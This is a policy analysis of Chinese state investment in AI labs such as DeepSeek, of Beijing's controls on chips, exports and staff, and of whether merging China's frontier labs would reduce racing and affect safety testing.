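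| Moonshot AI | Not known; led a round of over $3.5 billion | Not known | 战投观察 |

Only the DeepSeek stake is well documented. The other three are unconfirmed because they depend on one trade article. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the closest rivals of the four, so the evidence that the state holds stakes in close competitors depends partly on that article. Kling makes video, and its most obvious competitor is ByteDance's Seedance.

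Other state investors back competing companies too. China Mobile runs a 26 billion yuan fund that has invested in iFlytek and in nine quantum technology companies, which together cover nearly every main approach to building a quantum computer. A third fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry started in 2017, has stakes in 13 AI chipmakers. These investments resemble a parallel-team contest, but there is no sign of anyone dropping the weaker teams.

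State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data from the company Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). A young AI company may find it hard to avoid state investment, even if it never deals with the national fund.

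### What 0.28% of DeepSeek was worth

The fund paid about 980 million yuan for its first 0.28% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 350 billion yuan.

Two stock exchange filings support this figure. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of 350.9 billion yuan. Jiuan Medical paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies 357 billion yuan. The filings don't show whether all the buyers got the same rights, so voting shares may have been worth more than these prices suggest.

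The fund's vote could almost never change a result. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one. A third of DeepSeek would have cost about 117 billion yuan in June 2026, nearly twice the fund's capital. By November, DeepSeek's reported value had risen to 615.5 billion yuan, which raised the price of a third to about 205 billion.

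### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek long refused outside investors and relied on funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It began accepting outside investment in 2026 to pay for computing power and better employee benefits. The company has never announced its funding rounds, so figures for the amounts raised come from press reports, and those for investors' stakes come mostly from the company register.

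DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, although many people had expected the Big Fund to lead it, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The national AI fund contributed only 1 billion yuan, or 2%.

DeepSeek originally sought 50 billion yuan in its second round and had raised 105.5 billion by October. State investors supplied about 27% of it, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which is based on The Information's account of the round. The report says DeepSeek doubled its target because of rising prices for Nvidia's best chips and worries about an AI bubble. Strong investor demand probably helped too.

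| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 0 |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, with its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile | 0 | 8 |
| Citic Securities | 0 | 8 |
| An affiliate of China Life, an insurer | 0 | 5 |
| China Telecom | 0 | 3 |
| CICC, an investment bank | 0 | 2 |
| Others | 15 | 58.5 |
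| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

The second-round figures for the state companies are calculated from their shares in a partnership. All the second-round investors except the national fund put their money into it, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each one's share. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653%, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion. Adding the national fund's 1 billion gives the reported total of 105.5 billion. China Mobile's 7.6522% then comes to 8 billion.

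The state investors in the table supplied 27 billion yuan, or 26% of the money raised in the second round. Another investor has links to the state-backed chipmaker SMIC, and counting its 1.7 billion yuan would bring the share to the reported 27%. The register does not show exactly how much of the money came from the state, because many of the investors are funds with their own backers. One of these funds, managed by the investment firm Monolith, has 13 listed companies as backers, including a mining company and the drinks chain Mixue.

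### How Liang kept control

Liang kept control of DeepSeek by having the outside investors in each round join a limited partnership, which became the shareholder. In a limited partnership, most partners only put in money, while a general partner makes the decisions. The general partner of both partnerships is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company in which Liang owns 99%. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that Chengce's own share of the second partnership is only 0.0001%.

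After the second round, DeepSeek had five shareholders, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | Stake on 17 November 2026 | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, an older partnership | 49.70% | Apparently Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, for second-round investors | 17.27% | Liang, through Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli, for first-round investors | 7.04% | Liang, through Chengce |
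| National AI fund | 0.39% | The fund |

If Liang also controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as reports of his "absolute control" imply, he has 99.6% of the votes and the national fund has the rest. His financial interest is about 67.4%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

The first-round investors also promised to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange sooner. Only the national fund was exempt from these terms. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports that the fund invested directly, kept its vote and could sell at any time.

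China Mobile and the other state companies in the second round got no such exception. Each accepted a partnership in which a private founder casts the vote. According to 杨, some investors tried to negotiate through the fund managers, and most were told there was nothing to discuss. At least one state investor stayed out because its own requirements didn't allow it to join the partnership. Founders can set such terms when they have more willing investors than they need, so a weaker lab probably couldn't do the same.

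The state's combined financial interest in DeepSeek is about 5%, but only the national fund's 0.39% carries voting rights. When Asia Society described DeepSeek as partly state-owned in July 2026, the documented state holding was only the fund's 0.28%.

### Special shares, board seats and informal pressure

Special management shares can give a state body much more influence than a small stake normally would, because the company's articles grant the holder extra rights. The state body typically buys about 1% of the company and gets a seat on the board, sometimes with a veto over certain decisions.

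Among the companies that train large models, ByteDance has the best-known state shareholder. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. The subsidiary held licences for news and video services, so the state was probably interested in what ByteDance published. The purchase came before ByteDance's large language models and is weak evidence that the state directs their development.

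The national fund has different privileges at DeepSeek, where reports of the first funding round mention its vote and its freedom to sell its shares, but not a board seat or a veto. DeepSeek discloses very little, so the fund could have an unreported private agreement.

The state has stronger ways to put pressure on DeepSeek than its shareholder vote. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reports that the company plans to apply by the end of 2026 to list in Shanghai and hopes to start trading in 2027. The listing needs official approval, and the authorities stopped Ant Group's listing at the last minute in 2020. Liang, as founder, would therefore have good reason to listen to officials even if the state owned no shares.

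The National Security Law of 2015 also requires companies to support government measures to protect national security, a term it defines very broadly, according to Perry World House's *Engineering Competition*. The article cautions that enforcement varies between agencies and places, and that some measures depend on companies complying voluntarily.

Informal guidance is the hardest kind of influence to document because it can happen in a phone call, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence that it is rare.

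### Controls that apply to every lab

In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's best AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, along with NDRC officials. The talks covered closed models and open ones that anyone can download. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

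None of these proposals was in force at the time. The sources didn't know whether or when the limits would begin, and two said the limits might cover only future models. Later that month, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) still described Beijing as weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested one way to do it. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some official standing but no legal force.

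In April the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June Chinese authorities tightened their control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. They have also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad broke export control laws.

The Straits Times has reported that China extended its travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms. Although the curbs apply to all the labs, they can affect competition between them by keeping trained people in China, where rival labs can recruit them. A researcher who can't easily leave the country can still move from Alibaba to ByteDance, for example.

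The government influences which chips the labs buy through both subsidies and instructions. With Beijing's computing vouchers, a start-up pays 60% of the price of Chinese-made computing and 70% of the price of foreign computing, so the Chinese option can be priced up to about 17% higher before the foreign one becomes cheaper. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it did not ban all Nvidia chips. If the rising price of Nvidia chips was one reason for DeepSeek's larger funding round, then a year later the company still expected to use them.

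| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Foreign takeovers | In force; the NDRC ordered Meta to give up Manus in April 2026 |
| Overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data | Rules issued in June 2026 |
| Travel by top AI staff at private firms | Curbs reported in 2026 |
| Choice of chips | Larger subsidy for Chinese computing in Beijing; reported instruction against one Nvidia chip in 2025 |
| Foreign access to the best models | Under discussion in July 2026 |
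| Treating AI leaks as a national security offence | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups | Raised at the same meetings |
| Three levels of control for open models | Proposed by legal experts in May 2026 |

A ban on foreign access could ruin a lab that earns 50% of its revenue abroad but would barely affect one that earns 5%. Export limits would probably be harder on start-ups that rely on foreign developers than on Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large domestic businesses to fall back on.

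The takeover controls also mean that if a lab runs out of money, its founders can no longer count on selling it to an American company. They are left with selling to a Chinese buyer, raising money from Chinese investors or closing the lab. The state can influence all three without owning any of the lab.

### How small stakes affect the competition

An investor who owns equal stakes in two competing firms gains nothing when one takes business from the other. Economists therefore worry that common owners will encourage firms to compete less. If the national fund owned 0.39% of both DeepSeek and Moonshot, and DeepSeek took 1 billion yuan of profit from Moonshot, the fund would gain 3.9 million yuan on one holding and lose 3.9 million on the other.

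Liang, not the fund, runs DeepSeek. He holds 67.4% of the financial interest, so he would receive about 674 million yuan of a 1 billion yuan gain. That gives him a strong reason to compete, and the fund doesn't have the votes to stop him. The state owned all of AVIC I and AVIC II and could choose their managers, but it doesn't own all of DeepSeek and can't choose its managers.

Tencent is a more interesting common owner because it develops its own models and now owns about 4% of DeepSeek through the two partnerships. That stake is too small to make Tencent stop competing. If competition shifted 1 billion yuan of profit from DeepSeek to Tencent, Tencent would lose about 40 million on its shares, leaving it 960 million better off. Meituan, which also trains models, has a smaller stake. These links might still lead to cooperation, and some of the internet companies that invested reportedly plan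 to work with DeepSeek.

State money could instead intensify the competition by paying for more chips and researchers. It probably made little difference at DeepSeek. The state supplied about 19% of the money in the two rounds, but DeepSeek turned some willing investors away, so private investors would probably have replaced much of the state's share. The national fund's known spending of 5.4 billion yuan is also small, at less than 5% of what Tencent and Alibaba spent on AI equipment and buildings in a single quarter.

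The effect could be larger at labs that have trouble raising money. An investment from the national fund also signals that Beijing approves of a company, which may attract private investors. If investors expect the state to rescue its favourites, a stake of 1 billion yuan could encourage spending well above that amount. Nobody has measured this effect at the AI labs.

The strongest argument for the small stakes is that they give the state information. Chinese company law lets any shareholder of a limited company, even one with a 0.39% stake, see the company's financial reports and board decisions. The national fund is a direct shareholder, so it is better placed to request information than the investors in DeepSeek's partnerships, who received little about the company.

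If the fund also owns part of Moonshot, it can compare the two labs' accounts. This lets the state judge each lab against the other (yardstick competition) for far less than it would cost to own both outright.

It's unclear how much the government uses the information it gets as a shareholder. The industry and finance ministries founded the fund, but the commerce ministry led the talks on model exports, and Chinese ministries don't always share what they know. Officials can also question the labs directly, as they did in those talks. The shares probably add financial details that a company would rather not volunteer, but they aren't the state's main source of information.

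The fund could gain more influence as a shareholder by investing in smaller labs. It had about 55 billion yuan left in October 2026 after its known investments. That would buy only about 9% of DeepSeek at its November value, but it would have bought more than 40% of MiniMax at its June market value.

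## Would China merge its frontier AI labs, and would that reduce racing?

By early December 2026 Beijing had announced no plan to merge China's frontier labs, and no report of one seems to have leaked. Officials could be planning a merger in secret, but news of the aviation merger came out ten months before the new AVIC opened, and Caixin reported the trainmakers' merger about nine months before CRRC opened. The lack of news makes a merger of the leading labs in the next few weeks unlikely, but it is little help in predicting what will happen by 2028.

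The mergers that have happened are much smaller. Caixin reported that Tencent combined its language model department with the one that works on images and other media in July 2026. *谁会成为中国AI产业整合的第一批买方？* (2026), a column on the news site Sina, describes takeovers among companies that build AI applications. In one, the software company 彩讯股份 bought 基智智能 for 364 million yuan, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's reported value.

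State media have been calling for cooperation. In late November, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) quoted experts who want chipmakers and model developers to work together from the start of a project. None of them suggested merging the model developers.

### The merger that AI 2027 imagined

The best-known forecast of centralised Chinese AI research is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, China's leaders realise in 2026 that they are falling behind, largely because China lacks computing power. They begin to nationalise AI research and send all new AI chips, whether Chinese-made or smuggled, to one huge data centre. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent.

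| Subject | AI 2027's version of 2026 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state begins to nationalise AI research | Private founders and listed companies run the labs, and the state owns small stakes |
| New chips | One central site gets them all | Many companies, cities and universities buy their own |
| Research results | Companies share them through a state scheme | Labs publish many of their models and hire one another's staff |
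| Researchers | They start to gather in one group | They face travel curbs but can change employers within China |

The scenario was right about the shortage of computing power. Its merger of researchers isn't complete until 2027, so that could still happen, but it was wrong that the chips would already be going to one place. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found projects worth over 23 billion yuan that involve restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included local government ventures, regional data centres, state engineering groups and universities, from the coast to the far west.

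### Four ways to combine the labs

A single merged lab would look most like CRRC. A new company would take over the labs' staff, chips and models, probably by exchanging its shares for theirs. One management would then decide which model to train next, cancel duplicate projects and use the combined chips for the largest training runs.

Beijing could also put the labs under one owner but let each keep its own staff and products, as it did with the fighter makers Chengdu and Shenyang. The parent company would appoint the managers and divide the money, and it could compare the labs' results.

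The labs could also stay independent and share a state pool of computing power, roughly as China's telephone carriers share masts and its oil companies share pipelines. A public body would own the chips, and the labs would apply or bid for time on them. It could also refuse access to a lab that skipped a safety test, letting the state influence safety without owning a lab.

In the last arrangement, the state would choose one winner and give it the first claim on chips, public data and government contracts. The other labs could continue with private money but would probably fall behind. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate, since investors already expect the state to support it, according to Asia Society. The problem is that, before the state chose, every lab would have a strong reason to impress officials quickly.

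| Arrangement | Who decides what to train | What Beijing would need | What the teams would still compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged lab | One management | The founders' and shareholders' consent, or a new law | Chips, promotion and leaders' attention |
| Separate labs, one owner | Each lab, within a budget | A controlling stake in every lab | Customers, budgets and promotion |
| Shared computing power | Each lab | Enough good chips, and rules for dividing them | Customers and time on the chips |
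| One chosen winner | The favoured lab | Control of chips, data or large contracts | Being chosen, and then staying in favour |

### How far China has pooled its computing power

Beijing has made the most progress towards shared computing. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has put data centres in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 three central agencies published a plan to improve connections within computing centres, between centres, and between centres and their users, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). A Yicai headline in August had described a single national computing network as taking shape.

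Better connections let a company in Shanghai rent idle chips in Gansu, but they don't make two distant data centres work well as a single machine for training a frontier model. During training, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, so engineers prefer to put them close together. A national network is better suited to answering users' questions, because each answer needs only a few chips.

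Differences between chips are another problem. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that moving a model from one make of chip to another is expensive, and called this a major obstacle to using computing power flexibly. There has been some progress with running small models, which is much easier than training large ones. When SenseTime released a small model on 17 November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day, according to Chen.

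The leading labs are building their own data centres. Huxiu cites reports that Zhipu has built a one-gigawatt centre using only Chinese chips, and that DeepSeek plans to add another gigawatt in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. State planning may have helped attract DeepSeek to the region, but DeepSeek would control its own machines. China has therefore done more to share sites, power and cables than to share the chips that frontier labs need most.

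In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) calls this kind of system "managed pluralism". The central and local governments plan energy, data centres, chip supply and researcher education, then invite companies to compete. She quotes an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Her essay describes the current system and doesn't prove that Beijing would keep it in a crisis.

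### The case that Beijing would merge them

The best reason to merge the labs is that China has too few chips to divide among so many. The research firm Rhodium Group puts China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). If three American labs split 100 units of computing power equally and ten Chinese labs split 20, each American lab would have about 33 units and each Chinese lab would have 2. A single merged Chinese lab would have 20, ten times as much as each had before but still less than each American lab.

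That example overstates the gain, because labs also need chips to serve their customers. Chinese users and businesses consumed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. A merged lab would still have to serve most of these customers.

The shortage could get worse. On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for some shipments of advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China anyway. Better US enforcement would cut Chinese labs off from many of the chips they now get indirectly.

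Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, while their AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of that spending. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flow. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run. If several labs ran out of money at once, Beijing might arrange a merger to save their researchers and models.

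National security might also push China towards a merger. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, as a top priority within increasingly centralised Party planning. One lab would be easier to guard than ten. A dangerous new model might also alarm officials, as Anthropic's Mythos did in the United States because it could hack computer systems. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether the Party will also panic when a Chinese lab builds something comparable. But the article describes the American response as a de facto licensing system, which let officials control what the labs released without merging them.

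China's recent history doesn't fit well with AI 2027, in which China merges its labs because it fears falling behind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide the years since 2017 into four periods and find that the Party loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. In 2020, when many officials thought China had largely caught up, they cracked down on technology companies. After ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that China was behind, they softened their draft rules on generative AI. If this pattern holds, another American breakthrough would lead Beijing to give its labs more freedom, at least at first.

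A merger would be more likely in a confident period, and Singer and Sheehan saw confidence returning after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But they also saw a weak economy, and economic weakness had previously led Beijing to loosen control. Even during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, Beijing used fines, investigations and new rules rather than forced mergers.

### The case that Beijing would leave them separate

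The lead among Chinese labs changes hands quickly, so a merger would mean betting on companies that may not stay ahead. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which it called the world's best open model for coding. About a month later Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it in several outside tests and sold for more than four times the price, according to Huxiu. Customers and outside testers showed officials which lab was ahead, at no cost to the state, whereas a merged lab might not have built both models.

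The labs' owners would be another obstacle. Liang controls DeepSeek, and Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. *大模型“双雄”较巅峰期合计蒸发9000亿，解禁后迎来商业化大考* (吕 and 刘, 2026) puts the value of Zhipu alone at HK$718 billion on 7 July 2026. That was roughly 620 billion yuan, about ten times the original capital of the national AI fund. The state could avoid paying cash by exchanging shares, as it did with the two listed shipbuilders, but the owners would first have to agree on what each lab was worth. No exchange rate would have looked fair for long in July, when Zhipu's shares fell by 28% on the 17th and another 20% on the next trading day, then rose by 37% the day after.

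Local governments have their own interests. Beijing's city government backs funds that support one of Zhipu's major investors. Singer and Sheehan write that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Zhejiang's government is unlikely to welcome a merged lab with its headquarters in Beijing.

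Even AGI research has strong local sponsors. The city of Beijing helped set up an AGI institute in 2020. In Wuhan, a development zone is working with Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, a possible alternative to making language models larger. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* reports plans to extend the project nationwide. An official who merged every lab around language models would be betting against that approach.

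China's policy of using AI throughout the economy also reduces the need for one giant lab. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines, partly because Beijing wants them to. Singer and Sheehan explain that training a frontier model in every province would be too expensive, but a province can cheaply adapt an open one. A factory in Liaoning needs a good, cheap model and can already choose between several.

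Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. If so, they would have little reason to concentrate their resources in one lab. But this is not true of all the labs now, and may never have been. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, announced plans for models that train themselves and cited a report on superintelligence, according to Securities Times. Brookings says DeepSeek's Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also talk about AGI.

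A merger depends on whether China's leaders share these views. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that total state control depends on how each government perceives the risks and on sudden leaps in AI. This seems right, and it makes a merger hard to predict from today's policy. Without such a leap, a planned merger of all the leading labs looks unlikely in the next few years. Beijing is more likely to expand shared computing, favour one or two labs, or arrange a takeover when a lab runs out of money.

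### Would a merger give the labs more time?

The safety case for a merger begins with racing pressure, the incentive to take less care because a rival may get there first. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, describes this pressure. Liu writes software that helps AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to do this as well as he can within a year. He saw no point in slowing down because "other companies' models would develop all the same". He is one researcher writing mainly about his own career, and he doesn't say that DeepSeek skipped any safety tests, but he describes the reasoning that would lead a lab to skip them.

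A merger would remove the part of this pressure that comes from Chinese competitors. Suppose a lab that spent an extra month on safety testing would lose 300 million yuan in sales, 250 million to other Chinese labs and 50 million to American ones. A single owner of all the Chinese labs would lose only the 50 million. But if 200 million of the 300 million would go to American labs, the merger would remove only a third of the loss.

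The second version may be becoming more realistic. Asia Society reported in July 2026 that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue came from abroad, where customers can also choose American models.

Teams inside a merged lab could still race one another. After China's trainmakers merged into CRRC, its factories kept undercutting each other. In an AI lab, two teams might want the same chips for their next training run. A team that reported a worrying test result and asked for another month might lose the chips to the other team, and its leader might lose a chance at promotion. The lab's management could prevent this by rewarding teams that find problems, but only if management cared more about safety than speed.

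Political leaders could also put pressure on a merged lab. If Xi wanted a model ready for a Party congress, researchers in a merged state lab would find it hard to refuse, and anyone who resigned in protest would have no other frontier lab in China to join. Singer and Sheehan write that many private labs used to be fairly free to set their own policies on frontier safety, but may now hesitate to depart from what the Party seems to want. This could make the labs more or less safe, depending on what the Party wants.

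A merger wouldn't end the race with the United States. Liu wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and merging DeepSeek with Moonshot wouldn't change that concern. Many Americans reason similarly. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't.

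A merger could either reduce or increase racing between China and the United States. American negotiators could reach an agreement more easily with one Chinese lab than with ten, and inspectors would have fewer places to check. But American officials might see the merged lab as a national project to beat the United States, and tell their own labs to hurry.

### Published arguments about a single project

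*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Each team decides how much care to take. A careless team is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster. The danger can increase when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to one another, which supports merging them. But the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's progress. If Beijing put several labs under one owner, their researchers would probably become both less hostile and better informed, so the model doesn't clearly favour that arrangement.

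Hadshar and Davidson asked in 2024 whether Western countries should have just one AGI project. They thought a single project would reduce competition between Western labs but might make China race harder, so the overall effect was unclear. They leaned against the idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation. The same objection would apply to a Chinese merger, probably more strongly, since the Party already controls the courts and the press.

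AI 2027 has two endings. In the better one, the United States centralises its computing power and brings in outside oversight. China has centralised its research in both endings, and its pursuit pressures the Americans to keep going. These are stories, so they aren't evidence of what a merger would do, but they suggest that AI 2027 treats oversight as more promising than centralisation itself.

A merger might make it harder for outsiders to oversee Chinese AI. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so researchers anywhere can test them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the government's continued support for this openness is not guaranteed. A merged state lab would have less commercial reason to publish its weights and more reason to keep them secret.

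### What competition has done to safety work

There is little good evidence on how competition has affected safety at Chinese labs. According to a count attributed to SemiAnalysis in October 2026, only 9 of 857 models (about 1%) launched with published safety results. This suggests that publishing such results is rare, but it can't show that competition is the reason. Showing that would require comparing these labs with labs that faced less competition, or with the same labs before their rivals appeared. The total may also include many small updates that nobody would expect to come with a full safety report.

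A lab may test a model without publishing the results. Chinese regulators already check whether models answer politically sensitive questions as the Party wants, and they registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. A lab that reports to a regulator may see little benefit in also publishing its test results, and a state monopoly might publish even less.

Some labs promised more safety work while competition was intense. Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, 16 companies announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. Tang's letter of July 2026 promised resources on the scale of ten billion yuan for research into how Zhipu's models work and for building human values into them. That would be about twice the 4.7 billion yuan Zhipu lost in 2025. But it was only a promise, made in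 a week when Zhipu was trying to raise money from investors.

Researchers could learn more by following one lab over time. If Zhipu tested GLM-5.2 for six weeks but tested its successor for only two, after Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, competition would be a plausible explanation. If Zhipu's testing time stayed the same while its safety staff grew, the argument for a merger would be weaker. None of the labs appears to publish its testing times or the size of its safety staff.

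### Where aviation stops being a useful guide

The military could end a contest between fighter makers by ordering one design, but AI models have no single buyer. According to Huxiu, Chinese labs install private systems for governments and large companies, sell tokens to developers and charge consumers for subscriptions. If officials chose a winner, a games company in Shanghai could still prefer another lab's model. The state could direct its own agencies and enterprises to use the winner's models. That would matter a great deal to a lab like Zhipu, which earned about 74% of its 2025 revenue from systems installed on customers' own computers, but it would matter less to ByteDance.

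Models are also much easier to copy than aircraft. Any company with enough computing power can download an open model and start improving it the next day, while Shenyang had no such quick way to build on Chengdu's J-20 fighter. If Beijing merged today's ten leading labs, a new company could start from the last model they had published. To keep the merged lab's monopoly, officials would also have to stop new companies from training models, and they couldn't recall the copies already on computers around the world.

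Copying also weakens the usual complaint about duplication. Two institutes designing similar fighters each need their own prototypes and flight tests, and neither gets much from the other's work. AI labs that publish their models can study each other's and borrow what works, so the country gets more from a second team than it would in aviation, even though both teams spend chips on similar training runs.

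Rapid AI development makes a merger harder to plan. Even the aviation merger took ten months, and the shipbuilders needed six years to combine their listed businesses. Fighter programmes last for decades, so Chengdu and Shenyang were still the leading designers when AVIC finished reorganising. China's best AI lab might fall to third place during a ten-month merger.

Like aircraft factories, data centres are expensive and slow to build, and nobody can copy one over the internet. When data centres are scarce, their owners can also decide who uses them, much as the military could decide whose fighter to buy. If Beijing wanted to control the race between its labs, controlling their chips would be more practical than merging the companies.
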